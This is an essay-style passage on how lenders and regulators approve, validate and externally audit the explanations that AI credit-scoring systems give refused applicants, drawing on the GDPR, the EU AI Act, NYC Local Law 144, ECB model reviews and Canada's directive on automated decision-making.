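In the EU, the data protection officer's job under Article 39 of the GDPR is to advise the organisation, monitor its compliance and deal with the data protection authority, which is different from approving explanations. Article 38 forbids the organisation to instruct the officer on how to perform the Article 39 tasks, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may take on other duties only if they don't create a conflict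 of interest.

The Court of Justice explained in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) that a data protection officer has a conflict of interest when their other duties would have them decide why and how the organisation processes personal data. An officer who approves a credit model for use comes very close to making that decision, and would later have to monitor it. Even a compliance role can create a conflict. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit.

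A European lender's sign-off record should therefore have a line for the officer's advice, separate from the approvals. If management doesn't follow the advice, it should write down why.

### One officer or a committee

The opinion article in American Banker asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. The answer has to be an individual, not a committee or department. The case for this is strong. An executive who signs alone has a reason to read the file. When a committee of eight approves a faulty system, each member can say that they relied on the other seven, and a regulator has nobody in particular to question.

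The argument for a committee is that no executive understands the model, the law and the business well enough to decide alone. One person can also be bullied, or leave, or take the blame for a fault that others hid. Committee members notice different things. If five members each had an 80% chance of spotting a fault, and they worked independently, the chance that all five would miss it would be about 0.03%.

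Committee members seldom examine the evidence separately. If all five read the same ten slides from the development team, and the slides omit the fault, the committee is no better than one reader. The benefit comes from members doing separate work before they meet, which the five separate claims require. The best arrangement is probably a committee that questions the evidence and one executive who signs, with any disagreement recorded by name. The executive can then overrule a colleague on a matter of judgment, but can't later say that nobody objected.

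### Legal or technical leadership

Lenders also have to decide which profession should run the process. Applicants have a legal right to reasons, and lawyers are more likely to know which requirements the lender can't waive. They are also used to considering how a judge will read a sentence. But a lawyer could approve a well-worded letter that gives the wrong reasons. Lawyers may also prefer to keep candid findings confidential, which makes the record less useful to everyone else.

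Technical staff can check whether the reasons given for a decision are true, but they tend to treat the model as the whole decision. A validation team might spend months on the stability of SHAP values without noticing that a policy rule, rather than the model, blocked half the loans.

A lawyer might want to delete the extra paragraph about debt in the earlier sample letter, because every statement the law doesn't require is another chance to be wrong. A validator would want to keep it so that the applicant can check the figure. If either profession is in charge, its view prevails by default.

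The written standard should settle this kind of dispute in advance. Lawyers can lead on the legal minimum and the wording, and technical staff can lead on the tests, but neither group can sign off the other's claim. If the standard requires the debt figure, the lawyer can propose changing the standard but can't remove the figure from one template.

### How sign-off fails

An approval can be fully documented and still be worthless. The American Banker article points out that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, but argues that neither was designed to challenge anyone.

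Some people sign without access to the system they are approving. This is most obvious when every chart in the validation report came from the developer or the vendor. It also shows when the validator can't say what would happen to an applicant's score if her debt ratio were 30%. Before signing, the validator should have to reproduce some refusals from the stored inputs, without the developer's help. If a vendor won't allow this, the validator should mark the claim "not tested", and the launch should stop.

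Validators who report to developers may soften their findings, which is easiest to detect by comparing drafts. A first draft may call the letters "inaccurate", while the final version, after a meeting with the head of development, says they have "room for improvement". Validators should report their conclusions to someone outside development, such as the chief risk officer, who should also oversee their pay and promotion. The lender should keep every draft. A lender too small for a separate reporting line can have two teams validate each other's models, or have an outside reviewer repeat the tests that matter most to applicants.

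Approvals also become outdated when the developers retrain the network, a manager lowers the threshold or a vendor updates its product, but the old signatures stay on file. The ICO checklist includes keeping a record of each update, what changed, and how it affects the outputs. Comparing the version number in the sign-off record with the one in use is a simple way to find outdated approvals.

If the lender relies on the annual review to detect changes, a change made one month after approval could affect about 11,000 letters before anyone looks, at 12,000 refusals a year. Software can instead compare the model version, threshold, policy rules, reference group and letter template with the approved record every time it produces a letter. If anything differs, it should stop using the changed system and return to the last approved one. Vendors sometimes change a product without changing its version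 number, so the lender should also rescore a fixed set of test applications each day and investigate any difference.

Waivers are the hardest failure to spot from a single record, because each one may look sensible. Suppose the head of lending, whose bonus depends on the number of loans, grants the network a three-month exception while the developers fix its letters. The developers then need more time, and the head of lending extends the exception. After four such extensions, the lender has been missing its own limit for more than a year. The warning signs are that the same person requests and approves the waiver, and that its end date keeps moving.

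Someone with no lending target should grant waivers, and should have to see new test results before extending one. The board should receive a list of all open waivers, showing how many times each has been extended and how many applicants it affects. If nobody extends a waiver, the system should automatically revert to the fallback on the end date. The head of lending would then have to argue for keeping the network, so the validator would no longer have to argue for removing it.

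## What external reviewers can and cannot confirm

The lender pays everyone who signs its approval record, so an applicant or a regulator may want somebody else to check it. Outsiders have less reason to want the launch to go ahead, but they usually see less of the system and can vouch only for what they examined. An auditor who has tested a hiring tool for bias doesn't know whether its rejection letters are true, and a judge who finds one of the lender's letters false has not ruled on the other 12,000.

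### Four kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | When | Access | Independence | Power | What they usually review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditor | Whenever the client or the law asks | Whatever the client and its vendor hand over | The client chooses and pays them | To withhold a favourable report | The system's overall results |
| Certification body | Before launch, then periodically | Documents and procedures; sometimes data and the model | The client pays, but a public authority or accreditation body oversees them | To refuse or withdraw a certificate | The process, sometimes the system |
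| Regulator | Mostly after launch | Records and data it can demand by law | No fee from the client, though staff and political support vary | To order changes, impose fines or stop the system | The process and the system, sometimes a sample of explanations |
| Court | After a dispute | Evidence it orders the parties to produce, and experts | The strongest of the four | To make a binding ruling and award damages | One explanation, or one group's |

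Certificates are easy to misread. A company can get one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, by showing that it has suitable policies and follows them. The certification body doesn't check whether a particular applicant's missed payments lowered her score.

Regulators can read individual letters, but they have time for only a few. If 1% of a lender's letters are wrong and an examiner reads 50 at random, there is about a 60% chance that all 50 will be correct (0.99⁵⁰).

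A court can look at one letter far more closely, as the Austrian judges did when they appointed an expert in the phone contract case, but only after somebody sues. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an individual can recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, which may be too little to justify a long case about an $8,000 loan. If the parties settle, nobody rules on the explanation.

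### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Before putting a high-risk AI system on the EU market, a provider must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements through a conformity assessment under Article 43. Sometimes the provider can do the assessment alone, and sometimes it needs a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
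|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as emotion recognition (Annex III, point 1) | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. It can then choose to assess the system itself |
| Credit scoring, recruitment, education, public benefits and the other uses in Annex III, points 2 to 8 | The provider |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |

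The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) places credit scoring in point 5(b) of Annex III, so no outsider has to assess a credit model. When standards are missing, biometric providers must use a notified body, but credit-scoring providers still assess themselves, with less guidance.

A provider that assesses itself follows Annex VI, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The provider verifies its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system match that documentation.

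Under Annex VII, a notified body can examine the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If everything else is insufficient, it can also access the trained model and its parameters. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Neither route checks the explanations that individuals receive. Both cover the requirements in Chapter III, which include making the output interpretable for the organisation that uses the system, so a reviewer could ask whether a vendor's scoring model comes with usable reasons. But Article 86, in another chapter, requires the lender to give applicants the explanation. The lender usually writes its letters after the assessment is over, and nobody assessing the vendor's model would see the lender's 45% rule.

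Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 left this arrangement in place. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaces only paragraph 3 of Article 43, which covers regulated products. If the law on a product doesn't require an outside assessment, the manufacturer doesn't need one just because the product contains a high-risk AI safety component. The European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the old wording, but the rule for credit scoring is the same in both versions. The regulation also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for some third-party assessments, mainly where one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The AI Office must delegate these assessments to notified bodies, and the provider pays for them.

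Article 43 has applied since 2 August 2026, but in practice Annex III systems will not need assessments until the high-risk requirements start on 2 December 2027. The Commission could later use a delegated act to extend outside assessment to credit scoring, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

National authorities can still investigate a self-assessed system. For a bank's credit model, the authority will normally be the bank's financial supervisor. It can demand full access to the documentation and data and, if those prove insufficient, the source code. If it finds a breach, it can give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. An applicant can complain to the authority, which must take her complaint into account in its surveillance, but the Act doesn't entitle her to a ruling on her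 own letter.

### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best available evidence on compulsory outside audits of AI decisions. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. US employment regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. The auditor doesn't examine explanations, so a tool could have a ratio of 1.0 even if every rejected candidate received a false reason.

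In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit, and only 13 (3%) had posted a notice.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because an employer is covered only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders can't check. Some employers may also have sent notices by email or commissioned an audit without publishing it. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

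According to *Null Compliance*, most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's system and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out certain historical data if the report discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list reliable data and the choice of metrics among the unsolved problems. They work for an audit firm, so they have an interest in broader audits but also direct experience of the difficulties.

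The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Most of the difference must come from how they reviewed the companies, although nobody has established that all 17 were real violations.

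The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department committed to most of the audit's 13 recommendations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

A similar law on explanations would avoid one of these problems in US credit, because a lender must give reasons for a refusal whether or not it used AI. It couldn't escape an audit of its refusal letters by describing its software differently. But auditors would still need the vendor's cooperation to check the reasons, and a regulator would have to look for lenders that had skipped the audit.

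### Approval of banks' capital models

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses. Some calculate part of the requirement with their own models, which a supervisor must approve before use. In the EU, a bank also needs permission for material changes to these models, and must normally have used a broadly similar rating system for at least three years before applying. This is the strictest form of approval before use, because the supervisor can refuse permission, attach conditions or demand extra capital.

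Approval before use is justified because a bank that underestimates its risks can hold less capital, which gives it a reason to prefer optimistic models. Explainability has been part of the review from the beginning. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that in 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, objected to any "black box" that a bank's own staff didn't understand well. They also note that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk, so complex methods can still be approved.

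Approved models have still had many faults. In a review that ended in 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations of already approved models at 65 large banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. The review also raised risk-weighted assets, the figure on which capital requirements are based, by about 12% of the amount that the investigated models covered. This outside review found many faults that both the banks' own validators and the supervisors who first approved the models had missed or tolerated. International rules no longer rely on approval alone. They bar banks from using their most advanced models for some risks and limit how far any model can reduce the total capital requirement.

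The supervisor reviews the model and the process around it in order to protect the bank's solvency. A model that predicts defaults well could pass this review even if the bank's refusal letters gave applicants the wrong reasons.

### Peer review in the Canadian government

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers automated systems that federal departments use in administrative decisions about people and businesses. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. The government has revised the directive several times, so departments should check the current wording, but in outline it requires the following before launch:

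- at level I, where effects are minor and easily reversed, no peer review;
- at levels II and III, a review by at least one qualified outsider, such as an academic, a contractor or an expert from another public body, or publication of the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal;
- at level IV, where effects are severe and irreversible, at least two such reviews, or publication.

The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it. It must also explain more as the level rises, from a general description to a meaningful explanation with each refusal.

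The peer reviewer examines the system and gives advice, but the government makes the decision. This is cheaper than full supervisory approval, and publication makes it awkward for a department to ignore a serious criticism. However, the department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has some of the discretion that weakened Local Law 144. A reviewer who sees the design before launch also can't know whether the letters people receive a year later will be accurate.

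### The case for an outside signature

Conflicts of interest are the most obvious reason to involve an outsider. Everyone at the lender gains in some way from a successful launch, including the validator, who has to keep working with the developers. Separate reporting lines and protected pay reduce the problem without removing it. The European Central Bank's findings suggest that internal validation can leave many faults in place even at large, closely supervised banks.

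Explanations are also easy to manipulate. The experiments described earlier showed that a company can hide what its model relies on, or pick the explanation method that suits it. An outsider could guard against this by choosing the test cases and the reference group without telling the lender beforehand, but only with access to the model. An auditor who receives 473 letters and a spreadsheet of contributions could confirm that they match, but the lender could have manipulated both. The risk of manipulation is therefore mainly a reason to give reviewers access to the model, and an internal validator who can query it may detect more than an outsider who can't.

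The third argument is public trust. A refused applicant has little reason to believe a lender that says it checked its own letters, and an independent report would be more credible. But if a lender advertises that an outside firm has "certified" its AI, applicants may assume the firm checked the reasons in its letters when it only reviewed the lender's policies. The report should state which letters the reviewer tested and what the reviewer could not see.

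### Objections and replies

Limited access is the most serious objection. Vendors may refuse to explain proprietary models, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, and no audit can make up for missing evidence. The law can solve this, because Annex VII already gives notified bodies access to data and, if necessary, to the model, under a duty of confidentiality. A lender can also make access for auditors a condition of buying a model. If the vendor still refuses, the auditor should report that nobody could test the reasons given for the model's decisions.

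Few people understand explanation methods, credit law and statistics. The EU's experience supports this. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) acknowledges that national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues urge regulators to train their staff to evaluate AI models. But much of the work needs less expertise. A careful clerk can compare a letter with the applicant's file and the record of rules applied, while a specialist tests the method that ranks the factors.

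The cost per refusal depends heavily on the lender's size. If an outside reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of 473 letters and charges $200 an hour, the bill is about $23,700. That is $2 per refusal for a lender that refuses 12,000 people a year, but $47 for one that refuses 500. The small lender could have 100 letters tested for $5,000, or $10 per refusal. If all 100 were correct, it could be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of its letters were wrong, which is weaker assurance than testing 473 would give but still useful.

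Auditors also depend on the clients who choose them. If a faulty system has a 20% chance of passing any one audit, a company that quietly hires three independent firms has a 49% chance of getting at least one favourable report. Under the AI Act, a provider may pick its notified body but must declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another. The body must also report refusals to the authority that oversees it. Paid auditors of explanations need similar rules. Having a regulator assign the auditor, with the lender only paying the bill, would be better still.

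To address the last objection, that an outside signature dilutes responsibility, the auditor and the lender should answer for separate claims, just as signatories inside the lender should. The auditor should sign a narrow claim, such as "we recalculated the reasons in 473 letters and found one error", and the executive should still decide whether to use the system. Similarly, under the AI Act, a provider with a notified body's certificate must still sign its own declaration of conformity and take responsibility for it.

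### When an outsider should be involved

External review is worthwhile when mistakes do serious harm and are hard for the people affected to find. The right-hand column distinguishes current law from proposals.

| Stakes | Example | Proposed review | What the law requires as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and easily reversed | Refusing a small increase in a credit card limit | Internal approval | Accurate reasons in the US, but no outside approval |
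| Serious but correctable | Refusing an $8,000 loan or rejecting a job applicant | Internal approval, plus an outsider who tests a sample of explanations every year | No general duty to have explanations tested by an outsider. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools |
| Severe or hard to reverse | Ending a disabled person's benefits | Outside approval before use, then yearly samples | Canada requires peer review of higher-impact federal systems. The EU will require notified bodies for many biometric systems from December 2027, but not for benefits |

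Bank capital models belong in the bottom row because a bank's failure can harm people who never dealt with it. Approval before use would be excessive for ordinary consumer credit, because supervisors would need to examine every lender's model and every important update, and applicants would still face the old model's mistakes while they waited. Checking a sample of letters each year would catch wrong ones directly, which approving a model can't do.

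The external reviewer should draw the sample of letters from the lender's complete list of refusals, because a lender that picks the letters can leave out the bad ones. The reviewer also needs the stored inputs and the rules applied, and must be able to run altered records through the model. The reviewer could contact some applicants, with their consent, and ask whether the figures in their letters were right. Internal validators can check only that a letter matches the lender's file, so they would miss another person's debt recorded there by mistake.

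Some circumstances should move a system up a row. If the lender wants to launch its neural network under an exception to its own stability limit, an outsider should test the letters before the launch instead of a year later. The same applies when dozens of lenders buy one vendor's model. Each lender may be small, but a single fault could put false reasons in all their letters. One outside test of the shared model would also cost much less than dozens of separate ones.
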